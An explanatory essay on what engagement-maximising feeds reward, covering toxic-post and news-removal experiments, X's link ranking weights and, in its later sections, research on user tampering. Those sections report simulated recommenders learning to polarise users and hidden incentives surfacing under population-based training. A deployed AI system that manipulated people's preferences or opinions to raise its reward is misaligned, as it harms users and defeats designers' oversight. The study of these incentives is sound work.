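Toxic posts earn nothing directly and many people dislike them, so they might seem a better candidate for removal than ads. One common definition of a toxic comment is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing such comments.

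Researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter, and observed them for two weeks. A browser extension then began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for one of two randomly assigned groups, without telling participants when it started. The extension hid any text that a classifier predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic. This removed about 7% of the posts, comments and replies on their screens and lowered the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

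Over six weeks, the treated users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a 9.2% drop. They saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. These figures come from the January 2025 draft. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026 and again report drops in time spent, content viewed and ad impressions, with a shift to other social media.

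So a system that maximised time or ad impressions over these six weeks would keep the toxic posts. Some of the lost time went to competitors, which adds to the incentive to keep them if the system counts only its own platform. If every platform hid toxic posts, people would have fewer places to go and each platform might lose less.

One objection is that the platforms had already tuned their feeds for engagement, so any interference might have lowered it. To check this, the researchers showed posts to 4,120 people in a separate survey. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although doing so took time and earned them nothing. The result suggests that toxicity itself attracts attention, probably by making people curious.

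The survey also tested whether people valued what they clicked on by asking how much money they would want to read similar posts in future. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Swearing made no clear difference to the amount, and people rated the post with swearing as more entertaining than the clean version. A click therefore counts the same to a system whether the person enjoyed the post or would have paid to avoid it.

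Six weeks may be too short for toxic posts to drive people away, but a longer experiment had mixed results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives that promoted or added constructive posts and news. One also demoted toxic posts, and two replaced political posts with other posts.

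Averaged over the five alternatives, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A system that maximised time spent would therefore reject the average change on Facebook and Reddit but adopt it on X. The researchers suspect that these effects would last, since earlier work suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a platform change. Political hostility fell slightly, but people also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. The averages combine adding, moving and removing posts, so they don't show the effect of removing toxic posts alone.

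Not all toxic posts are low-value, either. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with 664 people that hid toxic posts for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect.

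Among the possible causes, loneliness changed the most, rising by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from large accounts. The researchers think users can still learn from a hostile post by someone in their circle what that circle is talking about. This is a single result from a fairly small sample, and it doesn't cancel out the harm that hateful posts do to their targets. But a system that keeps such posts to increase engagement might sometimes keep something its users need.

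### News that people want

Google has tested removing content that many people do value. Paul Liu, its director of economics, describes the experiment in *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (2025). From November 2024 to the end of January 2025, Google removed results from more than 13,000 European news domains for 1% of users in eight EU countries and compared those users with another 1% whose results it left unchanged.

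| Service | Change in daily users | Change in ad revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.77% | +0.02% (not significant) |
| Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles | −5.47% | −2.03% |

A system scored on daily users would keep the news in both services. One scored on Search revenue would score nearly the same either way, so even a small cost of carrying the news, such as a licence fee, could lead it to remove the news. Google's explanation in *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (2025) is that the lost visits were for searches that earned it little or nothing. For a revenue objective, e and F are both close to zero, although some people noticed the loss enough to stay away.

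Google was negotiating payments to publishers, so it had an interest in this result. *Google news revenue research 'self serving', 'pure propaganda' say industry experts* (Maher, 2025) reports that people in the news industry questioned the experiment's design. The consultancy Coalfire later confirmed that Google had set up the trial and done the calculations correctly, but its review doesn't show what would happen over several years, or if all users lost the news at once and heard about it.

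### AI-generated junk

Cheap generative tools have added a new kind of low-value traffic, and its volume makes ranking harder. *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines AI-generated videos on a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Some of the researchers work at Kuaishou, a video company. The platform introduced its own AI video tool in a channel for local businesses and services, and over the following year AI videos made up about 30% of uploads there.

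Viewers liked the AI videos less. In 47,288 matched pairs of viewings, people were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch an AI video beyond a minimum length, and 2.7 points less likely to finish it. Creators who used the tool got fewer views per video but uploaded more, so their total views were about the same as those of similar creators who did not use it.

The platform's ranking system, which learns from what people watch, gave AI videos less exposure. In 178,854 matched pairs, the AI video typically appeared 59 fewer times over 31 days and reached 90% of its total exposure two days sooner. When uploads of AI videos increased, the exposure of each new one tended to fall. In a comparison of two kinds of recommendation system, one that relied on the reactions of viewers in general showed fewer AI videos than one that relied on each person's own reactions.

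In this case, ranking on engagement reduces the exposure of videos people dislike without deleting them. But it ranks each video separately, so a creator who can make another for almost nothing can make up for low exposure by posting more. An entry fee like the one Zhu and colleagues modelled would make this more expensive.

Videos and creators were matched on measured characteristics but not assigned at random, so the AI videos may differ in ways the researchers did not measure. AI-generated videos are also not necessarily junk. The gap in viewing time was only about a fifth of a second, and some of the videos may have been good advertisements for a local restaurant.

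New accounts can receive a lot of low-value content before a system knows the user's tastes. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59%, as "AI slop", according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. The figure for YouTube Shorts was about 21%. Kapwing also reviewed 10,742 TikTok videos in 20 categories in May 2026, and found that the share was 57% for children's videos and below 2% for fitness, music and fashion.

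Kapwing has a commercial interest in human-made video, and its staff judged by eye which videos were slop. Their definition covers any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, as well as low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voices, so it will include some videos that people like. Kapwing also did not compare its count with one from an account that had been in use for months, so the count cannot show whether TikTok's ranking removes these videos once a viewer starts skipping them.

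The high share of AI videos on a new account is a little surprising after the Chinese result. A system that knows nothing about a viewer has to rely on other people's reactions, and doing so reduced the number of AI videos on the Chinese platform. One possible explanation is that the AI videos on TikTok hold the average viewer's attention better. This seems especially plausible for small children, who cannot tell when a counting lesson gets the numbers wrong and may watch to the end. Another is that there are so many of them. Kapwing's figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

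In January 2026, YouTube closed 16 channels under its policy against inauthentic content rather than leaving them to its ranking system. The channels had 35 million subscribers and nearly five billion views between them, so a system optimising for views would have had little reason to remove them. Critics complained that YouTube had also caught legitimate creators who make videos without showing their faces, which is the kind of mistake represented by d in the removal condition.

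## How a feed can demote links without a rule against them

Most of what users see on X, formerly Twitter, is ranked in a default feed called "For You". For years, people promoting an article on another site put the link in the first reply to their own post because they believed posts with links got far fewer views. Many readers want links, unlike spam. But a reader who follows one leaves the site, so a feed that optimises engagement may learn to show posts with links less, even if nobody writes a rule against them. X has published much of its ranking code, so outsiders can check part of this explanation.

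### A score made of predicted actions

For each post it might show, X's ranking model, called Phoenix, predicts how likely one particular viewer is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The notes that X (2026) published with the code give the formula:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight X gives that action. Reporting a post or blocking its author has a negative weight. After some adjustments, the feed shows the posts with the highest scores.

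Suppose a journalist posts a story on X in two ways. One post tells the whole story, and the other gives the headline and a link. The weights below are the ones X published in August 2026, and the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Full text | Headline and link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 2% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Repost | 1 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Score | | 0.058 | 0.029 |

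One viewer in ten opens the link. These viewers care most about the story, so half of the likes, replies and reposts would have come from them. They read the article on the newspaper's site and don't come back to react. The post with the link therefore gets half the score, although people were just as interested.

If the score also had a term for opening the link, with a weight of 0.2, it would add 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02. The post with the link would then score 0.049, still below the other post's 0.058, and the two would tie only at a weight of 0.29. So the designers can demote links just by giving a visit to another site too little weight compared with a like.

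According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, a post's score also includes 0.004 for each second the model predicts someone will spend looking at it. If the model predicts that the average viewer will spend ten seconds longer on the full text than on the headline, the full text gains another 0.04. The minutes people spend on the newspaper's site don't count as time spent looking at the post.

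Some of the missing reactions may be an unintended effect of screen layout. O'Brien explains in *X is changing how it handles links* that a page opened from X normally covers the original post, and apparently fewer people then like it or reply.

Phoenix may not need to recognise a link to predict these missing reactions. Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, reproduces the scoring code from January 2026, in which the request to the model contains only the IDs of each post and its author. Unless the live system looks up more than that, the model has to rely on how people have reacted to the post so far and to the author's earlier posts. If a newspaper linked in every post and got few likes and replies, the model would predict few for its next post as well. Someone who rarely posts links might lose little at first, whereas a written rule against links would affect both of them immediately.

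The published score adds up only the predicted reactions to the post itself, with no term for what the viewer would have done afterwards (F in the removal condition). This conflicts with the analysis of the January code by PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, which argues that people who follow links end their session, so they produce no more likes or replies anywhere on X, and that the model learns to avoid this. Lost sessions could still affect the ranking if X chooses its weights by testing which ones increase total time spent.

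### What X has said and published

In October 2023, Axios published a chart showing a steep fall in traffic from X and Meta to major news sites. Elon Musk, who had bought X a year earlier, replied that X's algorithm "tries to optimize time spent on X, so links don't get as much attention" (Axios, *Musk says X discourages links in posts*). He advised people to post long texts on X instead. If this is right, the feed demoted links as a way to increase time spent on X.

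X also obstructed some links on purpose. Axios mentions a Washington Post report from August 2023 that X was throttling access to news sites including the New York Times and Reuters. PPC Land cites reports of delays of up to 4.5 seconds on links to competitors such as Facebook, Instagram and Substack. Someone has to choose which sites to delay, so these delays aren't evidence of what a ranking model learns. They do make it more plausible that X's feed also had a written penalty for links at the time.

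By October 2025, X was denying that it penalized links. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, wrote "Links are not deboosted" in a post quoted in Roboin's *Is “posts with links are penalized” on X a myth?* (2025). That month X was testing a way of opening links that kept the like, reply and repost buttons on the screen. Bier said the aim was for all content to have equal visibility, which suggests that X thought link posts were less visible because they got fewer reactions.

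X released the code for the new system on 20 January 2026. The score was a weighted sum of 19 predictions, including whether the user would click on the author's profile or copy the post's address to share it. None was specifically for following a link out of X. One prediction covered clicks on a post in general, but PPC Land points out that it did not distinguish clicks that stay on X from clicks that leave. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (nisalrenuja, 2026) describes a new version in May that had 22 predictions, still with none for outside links.

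In July 2026, Bier told Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that he no longer needed to put his links in replies. The investor Paul Graham asked whether X had stopped penalising posts with links, and Musk answered, "We haven't for over a year." PPC Land (2026) reports the exchange and a comment from Steven Adler, an AI safety researcher, who recalled hearing that X had never penalised links directly but that there had been indirect pressures on them, and might still be. Musk's answer is compatible with this, since removing a written penalty doesn't change what a model has learned.

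Two weeks later, on 13 August, X published its working weights. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security news site, that opening an outside link had a weight of 0.2, clicking on the post 0.4, and copying the post's address 20. The weights multiply probabilities, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score at all, so these figures don't mean that X values a copied address a hundred times as much as an opened link.

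In the journalist's case, adding the 0.2 closes about two-thirds of the gap between the posts. X therefore gives some credit for sending readers elsewhere, but a post may still lose more in reactions than it gains from the link.

The weights have kept changing. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reviewed the early December version in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. He reported that the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight of a click had fallen to 0.274. He also found an inactive rule that would cut the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 70% if the posts attract far more link clicks than usual. If X turned it on, a written rule, rather than the weights, could reduce a post's reach because too many people followed its link.

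### The 94% figure

Marketers often repeat that a link reduces a post's views by 94%. The number comes from an October 2024 test by Jesse Colombo, who published the same post with and without an outside link. The version with the link got 3,670 views and the other got 65,400. PPC Land's July article presents the 94% as a finding from its own analysis of the January code, but the code contains no view counts, and X had not yet published the weights when the article appeared. Colombo also tested an older system. Musk has said that the feed became "purely AI" only in November 2025, according to Social Media Today.

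One pair of posts is very weak evidence because views vary a lot by chance. For example, a single repost from a popular account can multiply them. Suppose the natural log of the ratio of views between two equally good posts from the same account has a standard deviation of 1.5, which makes a four- or fivefold gap ordinary. Then about one pair in eighteen would differ by as much as Colombo's even if links made no difference. People are also more likely to share a striking result than a dull one.

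Even if the link did cause the drop, the 94% would not measure the size of the demotion. In the August 2026 code, the system starts from a few thousand candidate posts for each viewer, selects 50 by score and shows 35. A viewer doesn't see a post that falls just below the cut-off, so a post can lose most of its audience when its score falls only slightly.

The code does not settle the question either. When X released the January version, it withheld the weights "for security reasons". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the release redacted and said that nobody could really use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms, said that he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code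 of X’s Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann said that preferences that were written into the code in earlier versions are now inside the trained model.

The August release met some of these objections. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, it included the weights and the code that trains Phoenix, and X let outside researchers review it beforehand. But for experiments X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down versions of the model. Outsiders can now use the weights (w) to calculate a post's score from a given set of probabilities (p), but they can't find out which probabilities the live model assigns to a real post with a link. A learned demotion would be in those probabilities.

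### An experiment that could find the cause

Posts with links might get fewer views because a written rule penalizes them, because the model has learned to predict fewer reactions, or because people aren't interested in them. Telling these explanations apart would take many pairs of posts. A researcher could ask the owners of several accounts to each prepare pairs of stories of similar appeal and toss a coin to decide which story in each pair carries the link.

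If view counts vary as much as assumed above, a test with about 37 pairs would have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% fall in views at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 20% fall would take about 355 pairs.

The two posts in a pair should appear on different days, because when one author has several posts in the same batch, X multiplies the second post's score by 0.625 and the third's by about 0.44. Using different stories also avoids any penalty for repeating the same text, which could have distorted Colombo's test.

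Comparing pairs of posts from the same account would miss part of a learned demotion, because if the model uses the author's record, a newspaper's posts may score poorly even when they contain no link. To measure this, the researcher could also create new accounts, randomly assign each to always or never post links for several weeks, and then have all of them publish posts without links. If the accounts that used to post links now get fewer views than the others, the model has probably learned to predict less engagement with their posts.

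Repeating the test after a change to the objective would be most informative. Suppose X raised the weight for opening a link from 0.2 to 1 and changed nothing else. The full-text post would still score 0.058. The table shows what would happen to the linked post under each explanation, again with invented probabilities.

| Explanation | Viewers who open the link | Score at weight 0.2 | Score at weight 1 |
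|---|---|---|---|
| Learned demotion | 10% | 0.049 | 0.129 |
| Written penalty of 90% | 10% | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Lack of interest | 1% | 0.031 | 0.039 |

If the demotion is learned, the post with the link overtakes the other one. In the other two cases it stays behind, but the share of viewers who open the link distinguishes those cases from each other. To measure that share properly, X would have to show the posts to some viewers at random, because the feed normally shows posts to people who are predicted to react. A mild written penalty would be harder to detect, because if the rule only halved the score, the post would go from about 0.025 to 0.065 and also overtake the full-text post.

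X offers some precedent for a change of weights altering what people see. Bier said in August 2026 that people had seen "ragebait" mainly because the feed predicted replies, and angry replies counted as engagement. X then raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by the viewer's mutual followers, a change that did not refer to anger. Bier claimed that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, though Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reports no such improvement in its reporter's own feed.

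Outsiders can't set X's weights, but they can run the pairs continuously and compare the results before and after each published change. This would be less conclusive, because X often changes several things at once. The test that kept the reaction buttons on the screen was another chance to check whether lost reactions cause the demotion. If they do, link posts should have gained likes and then views among the users who got the new layout, even though no weight changed. The new layout would not have changed a written penalty on links.

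X could also test whether demoting links serves its objective. The August code can assign each combination of post and viewer to one of 100 fixed groups and withhold posts from a chosen percentage of them, although the default is zero. A similar tool that assigned whole users to groups could hide outside links from some of them for several months, much as Google hid news results. If those users spent more time on X than everyone else, demoting links would serve a system that maximised time spent, and if they spent less, it would work against that objective.

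## How to tell whether an objective rewards changing the user

The removal condition treats people's tastes as fixed, but what someone sees this month can affect what they click on next month. A system can therefore also raise its score by changing its users. Whether an objective rewards this depends on the causal paths from the system's choices to its reward. *Causal influence diagrams* show these paths by representing a decision problem as variables joined by arrows.

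### Drawing the diagram

For a feed that recommends one post at a time and gets a reward for each click, the diagram has four variables: the decision (which post to show), the user's preferences, the behaviour the system can observe (clicks) and the reward. An arrow from one variable to another means the first may affect the second. An arrow into a decision marks information the system has when it chooses.

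Users' preferences are easy to leave out of the diagram because the system has no direct record of them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give an example of why they should be included. Two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A diagram containing only the records would omit the preferences that explain this difference.

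With the preferences included, list every path from the decision to the reward:

- post → click → reward
- post → preferences → later click → later reward

A system that uses only the shorter path finds posts that people already want, as its designers intended. The longer path lets it increase its reward by showing a post that changes what they want.

Whether a recommender's objective rewards changing the user depends on its horizon, meaning how far ahead it counts rewards. If it counts only the click on the current post, a change in preferences comes too late to affect the reward, because people click before they read. With a chatbot, however, a reply can change someone's mind before they rate it, so even an objective that counts a single rating can reward changing the user's opinions.

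A path through preferences shows only that an incentive is possible. The next step is to find out whether the posts change people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing the preferences expected under a system with those expected under a baseline policy. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, it compares people's choices in a fixed situation. Google's engineers measured ads blindness in much the same way, by showing both groups identical ads. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose estimating the effect from interaction data before a new recommender goes live.

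If the posts do change preferences, the last step is to check whether the extra clicks later are worth more than the clicks the system gives up to get them.

### Instrumental control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced the term *instrumental control incentive*. A system has such an incentive on a variable if its choice can change its reward through that variable. In the paper's example, posts influence users' opinions, which in turn influence clicks. The blog post *Counterfactual control incentives* explains that opinions matter to a click-maximising system only as a means to clicks, but users would object strongly to having their opinions changed for that purpose.

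Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give an exact definition, under the shorter name "control incentive". Let D be the decision, X the variable in question and U the reward. Start with a system that follows an optimal policy. Now imagine that it makes a different decision, d, but that the difference reaches the reward only through X, while everything else stays as it was. Call the resulting reward U(X_d). There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation that can occur and some decision d for which

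E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where E is the expected value in that situation.

The running example is a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but putting a lecture online does not change who is ill, so there is no control incentive on illness. For the same reason, the definition excludes features of a user that a feed cannot influence, such as their age, however much they affect clicks. An older definition counted anything an agent would change if it could, so a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

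Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if it has a path from the decision D through X to the utility U. The absence of a path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the numbers, while a path means only that some set of numbers would create one, and the real numbers may not. The proof covers a single decision, but a feed makes many. The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is, which may differ greatly between two feeds with the same diagram.

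We can't tell from a control incentive why a system behaved as it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Control incentives also exclude side effects that don't help the system score. If a feed made people more anxious without gaining or losing a click, the test would find no control incentive on anxiety. A 2025 revision of the paper by Carey and colleagues adds "impact incentives" for variables that an agent will affect, whether or not it intends to.

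### Tampering that a system can learn, and tampering that it does

Kasirzadeh and Evans use these ideas to define *user tampering*, in which a recommender changes users' preferences or opinions because doing so increases its later reward. They give separate definitions for the opportunity to tamper and for a recommender's use of that opportunity.

- Tampering is *learnable* if there is a control incentive on the user's preferences and some change in them would raise the expected reward.
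- A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its trained policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

The requirement that the change raise the reward is important because the control incentive only requires the change to affect the reward, possibly by lowering it. For example, a feed may be able to bore people until they stop clicking, but it has no reason to, since this would lower its reward. The comparison with an imaginary world distinguishes recommendations that happen to change people from those the system makes because they change people.

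User tampering also differs from corrupting the reward itself. A system that rewrote its click counter would get credit for clicks that never happened, whereas in user tampering people really click and the counter records their clicks correctly. Anyone auditing the data would therefore find nothing wrong, and if the designers take clicks as evidence that people are finding what they value, the system will seem to have improved.

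### A simulated political feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learning system would find such an opportunity. In their simulation, a feed makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end of the session counts almost as much as one at the beginning. The five simulated users start with these click probabilities:

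| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The reverse happens for right-wing users. The researchers based this rule on work by Christopher Bail and others, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. They capped the probabilities at 0.75, a limit they call arbitrary, so that nobody would end up clicking on everything.

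The feed's only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. It learns by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the basic version over the neural-network version common in industry because it provably converges on the best policy. A neural network might have settled on a harmless policy that did well, even if tampering would have earned more reward.

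The trained policy treated left-wing users in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mainly left-wing and centrist posts, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed left-wing posts to the users, who now liked them much more. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right reversed. For the centrist, whom the polarisation rule does not affect, the policy recommended what that user already liked. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not included in training.

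The polarising effect was built into the simulation, so the simulation is evidence about the learner, not about people. It shows that a system rewarded only for clicks can discover such an effect by itself and use it selectively.

It is less clear how much the tampering gained. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever has done best, and it got a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying because the training settled on tampering every time they repeated it, even though a less manipulative policy was nearly as good. But the crude policy's ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so it also polarised people a little by accident. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks a feed would lose by not polarising anyone.

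### When changing the user pays

A simplified version of the simulation gives a rough answer. Suppose a user clicks on favoured posts with probability 0.4 and on opposing posts with probability 0.1, and that seeing k opposing posts raises the 0.4 to 0.75. Over h recommendations, a feed that shows only favoured posts gets 0.4h clicks on average. A feed that begins with k opposing posts gets 0.1 clicks from each of those and 0.75 from each of the rest. Changing the user therefore pays when

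0.1k + 0.75(h − k) > 0.4h

This simplifies to h > 1.86k. If k is 8, the horizon has to be at least 15 recommendations.

| Recommendations (h) | Clicks from favoured posts only | Clicks with eight opposing posts first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 14 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| 15 | 6.0 | 6.05 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 17.3 |

Over 30 recommendations, the length of the simulated sessions, polarising the user first brings in 44% more clicks. This gain depends on how much the eight posts raise the probability of a click. If they raised it only to 0.5, showing all eight would increase total clicks only in sessions of more than 32 recommendations.

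A horizon too short to reward full polarisation may still reward a milder version. Suppose each of the eight posts in the original case raises the click probability by the same proportion, 8.2%. Showing just one opposing post then produces a net gain in clicks from h = 11. At h = 15, showing all eight gains only 0.05 clicks, while showing four or five gains about 0.42.

Even a very weak effect on the user can increase total clicks if it lasts. Showing an opposing post instead of a favoured one loses the feed 0.3 expected clicks, because the click probability is 0.1 rather than 0.4. If the opposing post raises the user's later click probability by a fraction ε, the feed gains 0.4ε clicks on every favoured post afterwards and makes up the loss after 0.75/ε of them. For an effect of 0.1%, that is 750 posts, which someone who scrolls through 100 posts a day would see in about a week.

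Many systems have no fixed end and use a discount factor γ instead. Beginning with eight opposing posts then pays when

0.1(1 − γ⁸) + 0.75γ⁸ > 0.4

which is true if γ is above about 0.908. With γ = 0 it never pays, because the first opposing post loses clicks and nothing that happens later counts. A designer can run this calculation before launch, but it needs an estimate of how strongly posts change people, and that is usually the number nobody has.

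### Changing who the users are

A system can also improve its score by changing who uses it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender could raise its score by getting better at predicting its users or by making them easier to predict. The paper calls the second *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning that an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it receives. The shift can happen because existing users' interests change or because different people use the service. For example, a news site that recommends inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away and keep those with extreme views.

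An objective based on click rate can reward a system for losing users, while one based on total clicks penalises it. If a feed shows ten posts each to 100 people, and half of them click on 80% of the posts while the other half click on 50%, it gets 650 clicks and a click rate of 65%. If everyone in the less keen half then leaves, the click rate rises to 80%, but total clicks fall to 400. Scoring the mail network on messages per unit cost had the same weakness as using click rate.

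To cover this possibility, the diagram needs a variable for who is still using the service. If the reward is a rate or an average, there may be a path through that variable even when nobody's opinions change.

Such a shift is not always bad. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a car's collision warning, which changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts, as its designers intend. Making a news site's readers easier to predict can raise measured accuracy, but the site's designers do not want that.

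### How training can expose a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues found that setting γ to 0 may not be enough to stop a system from changing its users for later reward. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with plenty of capacity and training. A short-sighted learner can have an incentive to change its users that stays hidden because the later benefit doesn't affect what it learns. Changing the training method may *reveal* the incentive, even if the objective stays the same.

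They built two very simple problems to check for this, which they call unit tests. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the reward in the next round by 1. An agent meant to maximise only the current round's reward should therefore defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation represents any behaviour that gives up reward now to create better conditions later, such as showing a left-wing user posts they dislike.

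Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed. The researchers then added *population-based training*, a common technique that trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Many learners failed when the population was large, especially if replacements were frequent.

This happens because the selection process measures how a learner's earlier choices affect its later reward, while each learner adjusts itself only to its current reward. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 in the round on which it is judged, because it also cooperated in the round before. One that always defects gets −0.5. The cooperator scores higher and is copied, so the population comes to cooperate. When the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefited another, the failures mostly disappeared.

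In the second test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, both averaging zero, and was penalised by the square of its error. Predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected penalty in the current round. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other would stop varying in the next round and become trivial to predict. For a number with a variance of 1, a prediction of just over 0.5 raises the expected penalty from 1 to about 1.25 but removes a later penalty. Again, plain learners did not exploit this, but population-based training often led learners to do so.

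Learners can also come to cooperate without selection between them. Q-learning with γ = 0 and no population cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It seldom changed its move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated on the previous move too, and it credited the current move with a reward that the previous one had produced. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had to choose a particular starting point to get this result, and Q-learning always defected without it.

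Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article on a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and users came back more often if they liked what they were shown. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users changed faster as well, and usually collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it benefits from changing its users. As in the political simulation, the designers had built in the ways users could change.

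The result matters for companies that test their systems over long periods. Suppose engineers run several short-sighted ranking models for six months each and keep the one whose users are most active at the end. No model looks further ahead than the next click, but the engineers may still select the one that has changed its users the most. Long tests helped Google and Facebook discover that showing fewer ads and notifications could benefit them. Such tests would also favour a model that made people more dependent on the service, unless someone measured dependence separately.

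### Russell's claim about predictable users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, he argued that the way to maximise clicks is to change people's preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than to show them what they like. He wrote that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so an algorithm that learns to modify its users will push them towards extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Franklin (2022) makes the milder claim, in workshop slides, that recommending a narrow range of content makes people more predictable, which benefits the system's owner, though often nobody intends it.

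A more predictable user does not always click more. In the worked case, predictability and clicks rise together. When the user's click probability on favoured posts goes from 0.4 to 0.75, the best guess about whether they will click is right 75% of the time instead of 60%. But someone who clicks on only 10% of posts is more predictable still, because guessing "no click" is right 90% of the time. A feed rewarded for clicks therefore has a reason to make users more predictable only when that also makes them click more on the best post available, but a system scored on the accuracy of its guesses might do very well with users who rarely click.

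The forum poster accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes but doubts that it happens now, because changing people is hard. Any gain might be hard to distinguish from noise, or tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want. The poster adds that a feed may get more clicks from someone after introducing them to a new YouTube channel, but this gives them information and doesn't necessarily change what they want.

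The objection about noise is strongest for small services. Detecting a 0.1% rise in click probability, from 0.4 to 0.4004, would take about 24 million later recommendations in each of two groups, for an 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level. The real number would be higher, because this calculation treats every recommendation as independent. A large platform makes that many recommendations very quickly, but its learning system would also have to connect those clicks with posts shown days or weeks earlier, among thousands of other influences.

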